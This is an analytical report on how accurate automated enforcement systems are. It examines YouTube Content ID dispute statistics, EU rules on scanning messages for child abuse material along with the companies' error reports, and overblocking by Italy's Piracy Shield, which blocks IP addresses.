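YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Content ID accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the platform. The automated share was a little lower because rightholders enter some Content ID claims by hand. Only 7,626 rightholders had access to the system, and 4,454 used it.

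Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes. Some who lost appealed, and uploaders won 75% of appeals. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage at which the rightholder had to go to court, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

These figures imply a minimum error rate:

12,840,608 × 0.6742 ≈ 8.66 million disputes won by uploaders

8.66 million / 2,502.9 million ≈ 0.35% of all claims, or about one in 290

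Successful appeals would add to this, but even if everyone who lost a dispute had appealed, the total would only be about 0.47%.

The minimum assumes that every claim an uploader defeated was wrong. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the company also counts a dispute as won by the uploader if the rightholder doesn't answer within 30 days. Some rightholders stay silent because they know the claim was wrong, and others because the video is not worth an employee's time. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 claims in which rightholders expressly released eight and let 21 lapse. If that split were typical, rightholders would have conceded errors in only about 0.1% of claims.

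The true rate could also be much higher, because it depends on how many people with a wrong claim against them dispute it and win. If half do, 0.35% becomes 0.7%; if one in ten does, 3.5%; and if one in fifty does, about 17%. The dispute figures alone are not enough to tell which of these is closest. They are also not final, since people can dispute a claim at any time. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* describes counting disputes for an earlier report three months after the period ended, which leaves out later ones.

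The 0.51% may be low because the system makes few mistakes. People who put a hit song in a video generally know that they don't own it, and have no reason to object when the label claims it. The figure may also be low because many people with a good case don't dare to dispute, or don't bother. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, takes the second view. It argues in a white paper that Content ID restricts fair use, the American doctrine that allows some unlicensed uses such as commentary, and that creators would have nowhere else to go if the law made such filters compulsory.

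Some evidence suggests that uploaders object more often when they have more to lose. In over 90% of Content ID claims, the rightholder leaves the video up and takes the advertising revenue, so an uploader who earns nothing from adverts loses very little. Any copyright owner can also use a public web form to ask YouTube to remove a video. Uploaders contested 9.9% of those removals, about 19 times the share for Content ID claims. Part of the gap must come from worse requests, because YouTube judged more than 6% of web form requests to be likely false claims of ownership, but a large difference remains. A low dispute rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, as is a low number of complaints about school filters, though neither is evidence of widespread error.

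The first figures, published in December 2021, prove that some overblocking exists, as *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, concluded at the time. But the 0.35% figure combines wrong claims that block videos with wrong claims that only divert their revenue. Most wrong claims are probably of the second kind, which leaves the video online, while Article 17(7) is about whether lawful uploads remain available.

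The rate at which uploaders win disputes has not clearly drifted. It was over 65% for claims from the second half of 2023, about 70% in 2024 and 67% in 2025. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* gives a dispute rate of 0.54% for automatic claims that year and 1.13% for manual ones, so human involvement did not reduce disputes. Because the number of claims rises each year, more people are affected even at a steady rate.

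### A test with known answers

In a study that is still a preliminary draft, Arnórsson and colleagues avoided relying on disputes by uploading 15,740 private videos with blank screens and music whose legal status they had established. Two of their test sets bear directly on error rates. One consisted of 30-second extracts from copyrighted commercial recordings. The other consisted of freely licensed performances of public-domain classical compositions. YouTube's rules exclude these performances from Content ID, so every claim against them was a mistake.

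| Test set | Uploads | Claimed | Not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted recordings | 4,000 | 54.65% | 45.35% |
| Classical recordings that nobody should claim | 790 | 45.44% | 54.56% |

The software was good at recognising music. It identified the right work in 97.9% of the claims in the first set and the right composition in 92.6% of those in the second. But every claim in the second set was for the wrong recording. For instance, the software might match a Bach suite performed in the 1960s to a different artist's recording from 2010.

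Bad ownership data caused further errors. A single claimant appeared in 19.4% of the claims against the classical set, in some cases because the database listed the wrong composer. It listed one piece by Haydn, who died in 1809, as the work of Bartók, who died in 1945. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with false claims of ownership and note that YouTube's restrictions on access had not prevented it.

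The study also tested whether claims were limited to countries where a composition was in copyright, using compositions still in copyright in the EU. Where the US copyright had expired, 49% of the claims covered the United States anyway, compared with 62% where it had not. Rightholders seem to choose which countries to claim in for a composer's whole catalogue rather than for each work.

The unclaimed recordings were mostly from smaller companies. Content ID claimed about 94% of the major labels' recordings and 57% of the independents'. Not all of the unclaimed recordings are matching failures, because some independent labels have no access to Content ID and others may choose not to claim.

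Like the web addresses Edelman tested, these classical recordings are not typical of what the system examines, so it doesn't follow that 45% of all Content ID claims are mistaken. The study does show that errors can be very common in one category even when the dispute rate across the platform is half a percent.

The study does not test the Court's condition because it deliberately excludes fair use. Its test videos, which play music over a blank screen, are neither parodies nor reviews. To test the condition, someone would have to upload several hundred parodies, reviews and quotations that copyright lawyers had already judged, along with infringing videos that use the same works, and compare how the filter treated the two groups.

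### Automated takedown notices

Before platforms began filtering uploads, rightholders relied mainly on notices sent after publication, and much of the research on errors concerns these notices. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects platforms and search engines from liability if they remove material when a rightholder notifies them. Rightholders soon hired companies whose software searches the web and sends notices in bulk.

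The best-known study is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016). They drew a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from more than 108 million that the public archive Lumen had received over six months in 2013, nearly all addressed to Google Search. In 4.2% of the sample, the material plainly did not match the work identified in the notice, which suggests about 4.5 million such requests in the full set. This is a fairly solid error rate. In 28.4%, the request had features that raised questions about its validity, such as a poor description of the work or a possible fair use. This figure measures doubtful requests rather than confirmed errors, because the reviewers saw only the notices and the pages, and a court might have upheld many of the requests.

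Later researchers found it harder to examine the decisions directly. Erickson and Kretschmer (2018), in *This Video is Unavailable*, followed 1,839 music parodies on YouTube first catalogued in 2012. They found that opaque automated systems made it hard to study how rightholders behaved. Gray and Suzor (2020) used machine learning to study copyright enforcement across YouTube. Arnórsson and colleagues point out that both studies looked at removals, which are a small part of what Content ID does.

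TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search received more than five billion removal requests in 2025, over 20 times the 2013 volume. Many concerned pages that Google had never indexed. Such requests suggest that senders run their software carelessly, but they don't harm anyone's lawful page. The rates from 2013 should not be applied to this traffic, which comes from different senders using different software.

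### The Commission's review in 2026

The directive requires the Commission to review it, but no sooner than 7 June 2026. In 2024 the Commission assessed only the lighter rules for small new platforms. It received 37 replies, mostly from rightholders and their associations and none from platforms.

The full review began in May 2026 with an external study and a call for evidence that ran until 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Europe's next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality* expected the first clear signs of the Commission's intentions in late 2026 or 2027.

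A second consultation, open from 29 September to 3 November, covered AI, piracy of live events, payments to performers and producers, and scientific research, according to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*. Upload filters were not among its four topics. Commission staff said in 2024 that this review should include an overall assessment of Article 17, so the external study may still examine how often the filters block lawful uploads.

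## Scanning messages for child sexual abuse images

EU Regulation 2021/1232 allowed email and messaging services to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and for adults soliciting children (grooming). It did not order or pressure them to scan, whereas Article 17 puts pressure on platforms to filter.

In December 2020, a change in telecoms law extended the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, to webmail and messaging apps. Some companies were already scanning these services and now needed an exception to continue. The 2021 regulation provided one, on condition that companies limited their errors and reported them every year for each technology.

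This left the authorities with little leverage. The obvious sanction for a company that breaks the conditions is to withdraw its permission to scan, but the European Commission wants the scanning to continue.

### Four months without a legal basis

The regulation was temporary, and its last extension ran until 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by two more years. Talks between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, broke down on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), from Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU legislation, records that Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March. The permission lapsed on 3 April, but some companies went on scanning at their own legal risk.

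In July the two sides agreed on a replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881. It took effect at the end of that month and applies until 3 April 2028. Parliament insisted on excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), France called the wording of this exclusion very broad, but agreed to the text so that companies could resume sending alerts.

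The new regulation, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), sets no maximum error rate. Companies must again limit errors as far as possible and report their false positives for each technology. A person must confirm grooming and newly discovered images before the company reports them, but need not confirm matches with known images. Companies must also consult their data protection authority about each technology, although those already scanning have an eight-month grace period if they start the consultation promptly. Their first reports are due within six months, on a new standard form.

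### Five companies and their error figures

The form matters because of what happened without one. In November 2025 the European Commission published its report on how the old regulation had worked in 2023 and 2024. Five companies had supplied figures:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What it counted as errors | What it divided them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flags that human reviewers rejected | All automatic flags |
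| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal | All items it acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed | Appeals |
| Microsoft | None given | None given | – | – |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action | All automatic flags |

Google's figure, which covers hash matching, is the easiest to interpret. It means that the software's precision was 98.9% in the first year and 99.5% in the second. The error ratio halved, but there were so few errors that chance could explain much of the change.

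By contrast, Google reinstated more suspended accounts on appeal in 2024 (19) than in 2023 (10), although it reported fewer accounts to NCMEC (503, down from 635). If it suspended about as many accounts as it reported, dividing reversals by actions taken, as Meta does, would give an error ratio of 1.6% for 2023 and 3.8% for 2024. Google did not explain why it reinstated these accounts, so it is hard to say whether its system got better or worse.

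Meta counts every removal that nobody appealed as correct. In 2023 users appealed over about 254,500 items, 7% of those Meta had acted on, and Meta restored about 4.6% of the appealed items. If errors were equally common among the items nobody appealed, Meta would have wrongly acted on about 164,000 items that year, not 11,600. Errors are probably less common among those items, although someone who has lost an account over a family photograph may be too frightened to contest the accusation. The 0.32% error rate is best read as a minimum, like the share of copyright claims that YouTube's users successfully dispute.

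LinkedIn's 0% figure is the number of restrictions it reversed divided by the number of appeals, but it reported zero for both, so the rate is undefined. The number of appeals may not have been zero, because the Commission's list of complaints shows one for LinkedIn in 2024. LinkedIn's scanning figures are more useful. It processed over 49 million images and videos from the EU in the two years and identified three images as CSAM. If the software flagged nothing else, it wrongly flagged at most one harmless item in about 16 million. Its precision could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of those three flags were correct.

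Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate an error rate, although it had identified more than 58,000 items worldwide over the two years. It also said it had reversed its decisions on 34 items without receiving any appeals, so counting only successful appeals would have missed all 34.

Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers, reported much higher ratios, but they concern new images and grooming. Software has to judge these without a list of known files, which helps explain why moderators rejected more of its flags. Yubo identified 4,484 cases in 2024. If these are the flags its moderators upheld, they also examined around 670 cases that called for no action. In grooming cases, a false flag can lead employees to read teenagers' private conversations.

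Yubo's complaints fell from 1,159 to 31 in a year, while its cases fell from 7,720 to 4,484. The second figure covers only suspensions related to child safety, so Yubo may have changed what it counted.

LinkedIn ranks first by published ratio, followed by Meta, Google and Yubo, but this order mostly reflects the choice of calculation and the kind of content. None of the five companies published a false positive rate or estimated how much CSAM it had missed.

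To get comparable figures, the Commission introduced a standard form in November 2024 and required the companies to use it for their 2024 reports. They did not, arguing that it had become available only towards the end of the reporting period. That is a fair excuse for the layout of the reports but a weaker one for the missing data, because companies already had to report errors separately for each technology and supplied combined figures instead.

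Despite these gaps, the European Commission concludes that human reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm what the software flags. Only Google and Yubo reported the results of human review, and Google's results cover 3,410 flags over two years. Meta acted on 5.1 million items in the same period but reported only the results of appeals, so there is little evidence that the conclusion holds for Meta, which accounts for nearly all the material.

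### Two figures from outside the companies' reports

The Commission relied on other sources for the technology's general accuracy. One figure it cites, a false positive rate of 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, rests on a single sentence in Farid's congressional testimony. The Commission calls this figure an estimate in the body of its report but not in the conclusions.

Google's results show that such an error rate is a poor guide to how a system performs in use. At 1 error in 50 billion items, Google would have had to scan about 900 billion harmless items to produce 18 false matches. Microsoft would need more than 90 years to scan that many at its 2024 volume. This does not refute Farid, because Google may have used a different tool or a looser threshold, or its reviewers may have rejected accurate matches with images that should never have been on the list. But all these errors can harm a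 user whose account is suspended, and an error rate for the matching step alone leaves most of them out.

The other figure, 99% precision for Thorn's classifier, comes from an announcement Thorn published in 2021. The Commission wrongly inferred a false positive rate of 0.1% from it. That rate would have produced about 24,000 false flags among the 24 million items LinkedIn scanned in 2024, a year in which LinkedIn identified one image as CSAM.

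### Wrong matches and reports that are not crimes

Police who receive a company's report through NCMEC apply their own country's law to it. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 such reports in 2024. In its annual survey of sexual offences against children and young people, the BKA counted 106,353 of them as relevant under German criminal law and the other 99,375 (48.3%) as not relevant.

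This figure includes more than the filters' errors, although opponents of scanning often quote it as the error rate. A report may be irrelevant because the software matched the wrong picture, or because a company's rules or American law prohibit a picture that German law allows. The BKA's total does not separate these cases. A rough comparison suggests that wrong matches are the smaller part. If 13% of all the reports had been false flags, as at Yubo, they would account for about 27,000 of the 99,375 irrelevant reports. At Google's ratio for 2024, they would account for about 1,100.

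The kind of mistake that sends private pictures to a police officer matters little to the person whose pictures they are, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to reduce the number. If most of these pictures are on the list, or in the category, that the company meant to search for, better matching software would not help much, though narrower reporting rules might.

The German total also covers more than private messages. In 2024, 36% of NCMEC's reports concerning the EU came from chat, messaging and email services, and 41% came from social media and gaming platforms.

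Other countries' figures show the same gap between reports and crimes, though each country counts differently. Danish police received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. The Swedish authorities told the European Commission that several reports can concern the same user and that some describe nothing criminal under Swedish law. Latvia counts only reports that lead to criminal proceedings, and gave a total of 30 for a year in which NCMEC counted 6,618 reports about Latvia. Belgium switched to counting only actionable reports in 2024, and its total fell from 11,910 to 4,284. A reader who missed the note explaining the change might conclude that reported abuse had dropped by almost two thirds.

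### Who checks the reference lists

Concentrix, the contractor that found very few errors on NCMEC's list, judged each entry by US federal law. An image can be illegal under that law but legal in Germany or Sweden, so a list with a nearly perfect audit result can still produce a large share of irrelevant reports. The audit also did not cover other lists, such as the one kept by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline.

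Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn told the Commission that their analysts review items on hash lists or check the quality of existing hashes. The Commission gives no results for these internal checks. The preamble to the 2026 regulation describes the lists as databases of "verified" material, but the conditions for scanning do not require an outside audit of any list. The Commission's proposed permanent law would have an independent centre verify the material.

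### Matches that nobody has viewed

American courts have had to decide how far to trust a hash match when no person has looked at the file. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but leaves private companies free to search their own services. If a company has already examined something, police can usually examine it without a warrant, provided they go no further than the company did. The difficulty arises when a police officer opens a file that software matched but nobody at the company opened.

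In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), a federal appeals court found no Fourth Amendment violation. It reasoned that the hash match had already made the files' contents practically certain, so the detective who opened them only confirmed what the company's search had shown. Another appeals court agreed in *United States v. Miller* (2020), partly because the defendant had not contested the evidence that hash matching was highly reliable.

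A third court disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had matched four email attachments, and a federal agent opened them without a warrant. The court held that the agent's search went further than Google's because he learned what the pictures showed, which was not in Google's report. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), a fourth court took the same view of the search but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

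According to Google's later European figures, its reviewers rejected about one in 88 hash matches in 2023. If that rate is typical, a match is an excellent reason for a judge to grant a warrant, but it is less certain than the first two courts assumed. The European rules have the same weakness, since they let companies report matches with known images without anyone viewing the matched files.

### The argument over proportionality

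Supporters of scanning argue that police would not otherwise learn of many of these crimes. On the day Parliament rejected the extension, Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern about the expiry of the scanning rules, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. NCMEC says detection has already fallen on encrypted services. Reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1.02 million in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the worldwide fall in reports partly to encryption and to companies that stopped looking. If NCMEC is right, the decline reflects less detection rather than less abuse.

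Matching known images also has a benefit that arrest figures do not measure. Pictures of abuse can circulate for years, and each copy a company removes spares the victim some further exposure. This is a strong argument for matching even when a report leads to no investigation.

Some of the numbers used to support scanning are much weaker. In *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, the centre-right EPP Group in the European Parliament claimed that the lapse of the old rules meant up to 55,000 missed reports a day. That is almost exactly NCMEC's daily average for the whole world in 2024. Reports concerning the EU averaged about 2,600 a day, about 940 of them from messaging and email services.

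The number of children identified is also hard to interpret. Germany reported 19,344 for 2024, but this includes victims whose cases did not involve a company's report, or even the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC's reports and found six, though its figure may not be typical. Identifying six children is a serious reason to scan, but the two countries' figures can't be added together to measure the effect of scanning because they count different things.

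The European Commission acknowledges that the data are insufficient to say definitively whether the regulation was proportionate, but concludes that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". It had received no information on whether companies used the least intrusive technology available or had assessed the privacy risks beforehand, though both were conditions for being allowed to scan.

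The Commission's conclusion reverses the usual burden of proof. Under EU law, a restriction of a fundamental right must be necessary and proportionate, and those who want the restriction must show that it is. A lack of contrary evidence proves little when the companies have not supplied the figures that might contain it. The Commission's best reply is that abuse harms children so severely that it would be inappropriate to weigh the drawbacks of scanning against the number of children rescued. That is a good reason not to require a minimum number of rescues, but it does not explain why companies should be excused from reporting their errors properly.

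Many critics would object even to an accurate filter. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports the association's view that searches of private messages should require concrete suspicion and a judge's order, and should be limited to identified suspects and known material.

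### The permanent law

This is close to Parliament's position on the permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022. The original proposal would have extended scanning to encrypted messages by checking them on users' devices before encryption. Parliament rejected this, and the member states did too after years of negotiation, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The position the governments agreed on in November 2025 still included voluntary scanning, which Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, called "warrantless, error-prone mass surveillance" (Euronews, 2025).

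The remaining dispute is over whose messages may be searched. The Commission and the Council want to make the temporary permission for voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament wants to replace it with compulsory searches that target individual users, require a judge's approval and cover only known material.

Parliament's version would change the accuracy of the results as well as the legal basis. Unlawful images are presumably far more common in the accounts of people already under suspicion than in everyone's messages, so a much larger share of the images the software flagged would be unlawful, even if its false positive rate stayed the same. But Parliament's version would miss offenders whom nobody yet suspects, and finding them is the main purpose of general scanning.

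Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that a sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats. By the end of November, Ireland, which was chairing the Council, was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of its political groups, according to a leaked German diplomatic report. The Irish presidency denied having contacted the group leaders.

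Another leak, published on 1 December, showed that Ireland had proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow companies to scan messages on users' devices. Breyer (2026) reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers had signed an open letter against scanning without suspicion. The negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, but as of 2 December, Reuter considered this far from certain.

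## Live site blocking in Italy and Spain

The systems that Italy and Spain use against pirate streams of live football block internet addresses, whereas copyright filters and message scanners compare files. The accuracy of a block therefore depends on what else is at the address, both during the match and afterwards. The systems also have to work within minutes, because an ordinary court order would arrive after the match was over.

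### From a ticket to a block

Italy's parliament unanimously passed an anti-piracy law in July 2023. To carry it out, the communications regulator, AGCOM, runs a platform called Piracy Shield, which began blocking in February 2024. *90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Twente, reports that SP Tech, an IT firm closely associated with a law firm, donated the software. According to *Standing up for the open Internet*, a blog post by Nemeroff and Terrell for the US network company Cloudflare, that law firm represents Serie A, the football league that is one of the platform's main beneficiaries.

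A block goes through five steps:

1. AGCOM accredits a rightsholder, which submits a technical report on how it collects evidence.
2. AGCOM issues an order against an unlawful broadcast. The order also covers addresses that pirates use later for the same content, and the rightsholder can add these itself.
3. During a match, the rightsholder opens a ticket on the platform, lists the domain names and addresses to block, and attaches evidence of the stream.
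4. The software checks that the ticket is complete and that no entry is on a whitelist of protected addresses, such as government sites. It then passes the entries to internet providers automatically.
5. The providers block them within 30 minutes.

Neither AGCOM nor the providers examine the evidence before the block. In April 2025 the European Commission asked AGCOM how far it verifies what rightsholders submit. AGCOM replied that the platform automatically assesses whether a ticket is complete and meets the rules (European Commission, 2025), which means the software checks that evidence is attached but not that it is correct. Officials consider the merits only if someone complains.

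A rightsholder is legally responsible for the accuracy of its tickets and can withdraw a mistaken one within 24 hours. Under rules from July 2025, AGCOM may also suspend a rightsholder that breaks the platform's conditions (Marchisotti and Ciapparelli, 2025, *AGCOM amends the Regulation on the protection of copyright*). ISOC Italy (2026), the Italian chapter of the Internet Society, objects that people harmed by a mistake get no compensation and that providers cannot refuse even an obviously wrong order. It suggests charging a fee for each reported site to discourage careless reports.

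### Why one block can take down thousands of sites

A website has a domain name, which people type, and an IP address, which is the number of the machine that serves it. A user's device looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), a kind of directory, and then connects to the machine at that address.

An internet provider can block a site by its domain name or its IP address. If the provider's DNS server doesn't return the address for a name, users lose access to that name. If the provider drops all traffic to the address, users lose access to everything hosted there, which may include hundreds of websites as well as email servers. The server at that address uses the name in each request to select the right site, but blocked requests never reach it.

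IP address sharing is most extreme at content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors and protect them from attacks. Cloudflare, one of the largest, says a single address can serve thousands of domains, as quoted in TorrentFreak's *Piracy Crisis*. In February 2024, less than a month after Piracy Shield started, providers blocked one Cloudflare address, which made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. According to Nemeroff and Terrell, these included Ukrainian government sites for schools and scientific research.

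The other major failure began at 18:56 on Saturday 19 October 2024, when a rightsholder reported drive.usercontent.google.com. Google Drive and YouTube both rely on that domain and stopped working in Italy for several hours. Some users had trouble into the next day because DNS servers temporarily store old answers. DNS blocking is normally the more precise method, but it did not limit the damage this time because the reported target was itself a domain. The whitelist would have stopped the ticket only if someone had already added that domain.

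AGCOM now tells rightsholders not to report content delivery networks, cloud storage or similar shared services. In June 2025, the blocklist still contained 94 addresses associated with Akamai, another large delivery network. It had once included a Google address that Telecom Italia used to show people the notice that a site was blocked.

### Rebuilding the secret list

AGCOM does not publish the blocklist and has refused freedom of information requests for it. Since 2025, people have been able to check one address or domain at a time on its website. Infotech, an Italian internet provider, runs a similar page. It also publishes the number of blocks in each ticket and shows the addresses with part of each one masked.

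Prado, a co-author of the Twente study, writes in the summary *Live-Event Blocking at Scale* that someone had also been posting what looked like the full list on the code-sharing site GitHub since October 2024. A note beside the list described the data as randomly generated. To test this claim, the researchers looked up all 7,624 addresses blocked up to 4 February 2025 on AGCOM's page. They did this by hand because the page kept out automated queries. The results matched those from Infotech's page, so the researchers used Infotech to check the rest.

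The validated list contained 10,918 addresses on 4 June 2025. Providers were still blocking 10,766 of them (98.6%), and AGCOM had lifted the other 152 blocks. Infotech counted 10,835 active address blocks that day, so the leak omitted very few of them.

The researchers then looked for lawful sites at these addresses. They searched DNS records for about 262 million domains, along with 1.8 billion names from public logs of security certificates, and found 7,114 names that the blocks affected but no ticket had listed. Of these, 1,931 still responded as websites. They opened each one and classified 617 as streaming sites and 510 as unrelated to streaming. They could not classify the other 804, many of which showed only a placeholder or an access error.

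Blocks on 131 addresses caused 508 of the 510 confirmed cases. The affected sites included hotels, restaurants, company pages and 19 Albanian sites at a single address. Nine of the affected sites were Italian. A marketing company's site was unreachable from Italy, while those of a car mechanic, an accountant, a convent and several shops had lost one of the two servers that translate their names into addresses. These other sites would have gone offline if the second server had failed.

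Another 665 lawful sites had been blocked at some point since February 2024 but no longer were. Affected domains were blocked for about 320 days on average.

The error rate differs greatly depending on whether it is calculated over blocked addresses or affected websites. Of the 10,766 blocked addresses, 131 (1.2%) demonstrably affected a lawful website. But among the affected sites that the researchers could classify, 45% had nothing to do with streaming. Neither figure measures how often the rightsholders' tickets were correct, because the researchers had no access to the evidence and could not test whether a pirate had used each address.

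Sommese and colleagues rightly call their count a lower bound. Their DNS data did not cover the whole internet, and they counted only sites that still responded in 2025. They did not look for failures of email, apps or databases that connect directly to an address. They also assumed that every domain a rightsholder had named was a pirate site and excluded those domains from the count. Under that rule, the domain in the Google Drive failure would not count as an error.

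Two other limitations could make the count too high. The researchers worked from outside Italy to comply with Italian law, so they inferred from the list that a site was unreachable there instead of trying to open it. They also judged sites by their landing pages, and a pirate service could have a harmless one. Neither problem is likely to account for several hundred hotel, shop and personal sites.

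### Correct blocks that become wrong

Many of the 131 addresses were probably correct targets at first. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so when a pirate leaves, the next customer inherits the blocked address. The block then becomes a mistake, even though nobody has changed the list or the software.

In early February 2024, Italy's Piracy Shield began blocking an IP address belonging to the German firm Hetzner. In May, the block disrupted 325 domains for 16 days at a Portuguese hosting company that was renting the address. The company noticed only because it lost email contact with its Italian customers, and it asked Hetzner for a replacement address without knowing about the block.

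Companies also lease out ranges of addresses, which speeds up turnover. The researchers found 453 addresses that came onto the leasing market only after providers had blocked them, and 451 of these were still on the list. IPXO, a leasing broker, confirmed that different companies had since taken over 250 of the blocked addresses on its marketplace. Only about half of all blocked addresses responded to a scan, which suggests that pirates had abandoned many of them.

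AGCOM's first draft of the rules, in 2023, would have ended each block when the match ended. Most respondents to a public consultation had reservations. They argued that court-ordered blocks were permanent, that temporary ones would be harder to manage, and that proven pirate sites should stay blocked. AGCOM dropped the time limit. Some internet providers had asked as early as 2022 for a way to unblock addresses that had passed to lawful users.

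The argument about proven pirate sites is reasonable for domain names, which usually stay with the person who registered them, although the researchers found 119 blocked domains that someone had registered again after the block. The argument is much weaker for IP addresses, because a pirate can leave one within a day and the block then affects the next user, who has done nothing wrong.

In October 2024, parliament allowed AGCOM to release IP addresses and domains after six months, but AGCOM told the Commission that releases would depend on how close the system was to its capacity. Consistent with this, by June 2025 AGCOM had unblocked 56% of the domains on the list but only 1.4% of the addresses. The platform could initially hold 18,000 of each. It reached the limit for domains within six months but never came close to the limit for addresses. AGCOM says it made room by unblocking domains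 that rightsholders reported as no longer active. Most of the corrections therefore happened because the list was full, and they did not help lawful users who had taken over blocked addresses.

### Appealing against a secret block

Anyone with a sufficient interest can complain to AGCOM within five days of a block, and AGCOM then has ten days to decide. The block stays in force in the meantime.

A site owner first has to find out about the block, though, and AGCOM's search page helps only people who already suspect one. AGCOM points out that providers must redirect visitors to a notice explaining the block and how to complain, but this doesn't notify the owner. When a provider drops traffic to an address instead, visitors usually see only a page that never loads. ISOC Italy wants users to be able to tell clearly whether a site is blocked or has a technical fault.

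The five-day limit helps even less with drift, because someone who rents an address six months after it was blocked has already missed the deadline. The 2025 rules let authorised parties request the release of addresses that pirates no longer use, but in April 2026 ISOC Italy still found no rapid or effective procedure for addresses that had changed hands.

### Wider scope and a looser definition

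Piracy Shield began with live sport, mainly football. In July 2025 AGCOM extended it to other live broadcasts and to first showings of films, series and entertainment programmes. In January 2026, shortly before the Winter Olympics in Italy, the International Olympic Committee sent AGCOM a request (AGCOM, 2026).

The October 2024 amendment also extended the blocking requirement to providers of public DNS services and virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another server. The requirement applies wherever the providers are based. AGCOM called on them to register with the platform that month, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. By the time of the Twente study, the researchers knew of only one service that had begun to comply, Google's public DNS.

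Parliament also allowed providers to block addresses used "predominantly" for unlawful activity, where previously the use had to be exclusively unlawful. The law does not define "predominantly". If one pirate stream shares an address with 50 small businesses, nearly all the sites are lawful, but almost all the traffic on a Sunday evening may be piracy. AGCOM says rightsholders must judge each case by proportionality and reasonableness, and consult the regulator when in doubt.

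The change has a sensible rationale, since under the old test a pirate could have protected an address by putting one lawful page on it. But it also changes which blocks count as errors. A block that takes down the 50 businesses was an error under the old wording and may be correct under the new one, so an audit could find that accuracy had improved even though the businesses were still offline.

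### AGCOM's defence and the Cloudflare fine

AGCOM mainly argues that blocking must be fast. It cites a 2021 resolution in which the European Parliament said that illegal sports streams do the most harm in their first 30 minutes. It also points to its whitelist, the technical reports it requires from rightsholders and the Italian court decisions in its favour. The need for speed is a good case for blocking quickly during a match, but it does not explain why an address should still be blocked a year later. Parliament also supported real-time removal only where there was no doubt about who owned the rights or that the broadcast was unauthorised.

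Piracy Shield had blocked over 65,000 domain names and about 14,000 IP addresses by January 2026, according to Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance*. By October the totals had risen to over 121,000 and 20,000, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). These totals don't show how many of the blocks were correct, or whether fewer people watch pirate streams. The Twente researchers found that 4,039 of 6,630 blocked domains later pointed to at least one address that was not on the list, so people using a DNS service that ignores the blocklist could probably still reach many of them.

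Elisa Giomi, an AGCOM commissioner, has called for the platform's suspension. In June 2026 she publicly disputed the claim that the platform makes no mistakes, according to Libero 24x7's *Non è vero che non sbaglia*.

Giomi also cast the only vote against fining Cloudflare. In February 2025 AGCOM had ordered the company to stop its DNS service from resolving the listed domains and to stop routing traffic to the listed addresses. Cloudflare did not comply, and in January 2026 AGCOM announced that it had fined the company €14,247,698.56. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, AGCOM cited a prolonged and repeated refusal to cooperate. Cloudflare argues that the law caps such fines at 2% of revenue in Italy, which would have been about €140,000, and that AGCOM wrongly used the company's worldwide revenue.

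ISOC Italy agrees with much of Cloudflare's criticism of the platform but not with the company's refusal to obey the law. It is unconvinced by Cloudflare's claim that DNS blocking is technically impossible, because much smaller Italian companies already do it.

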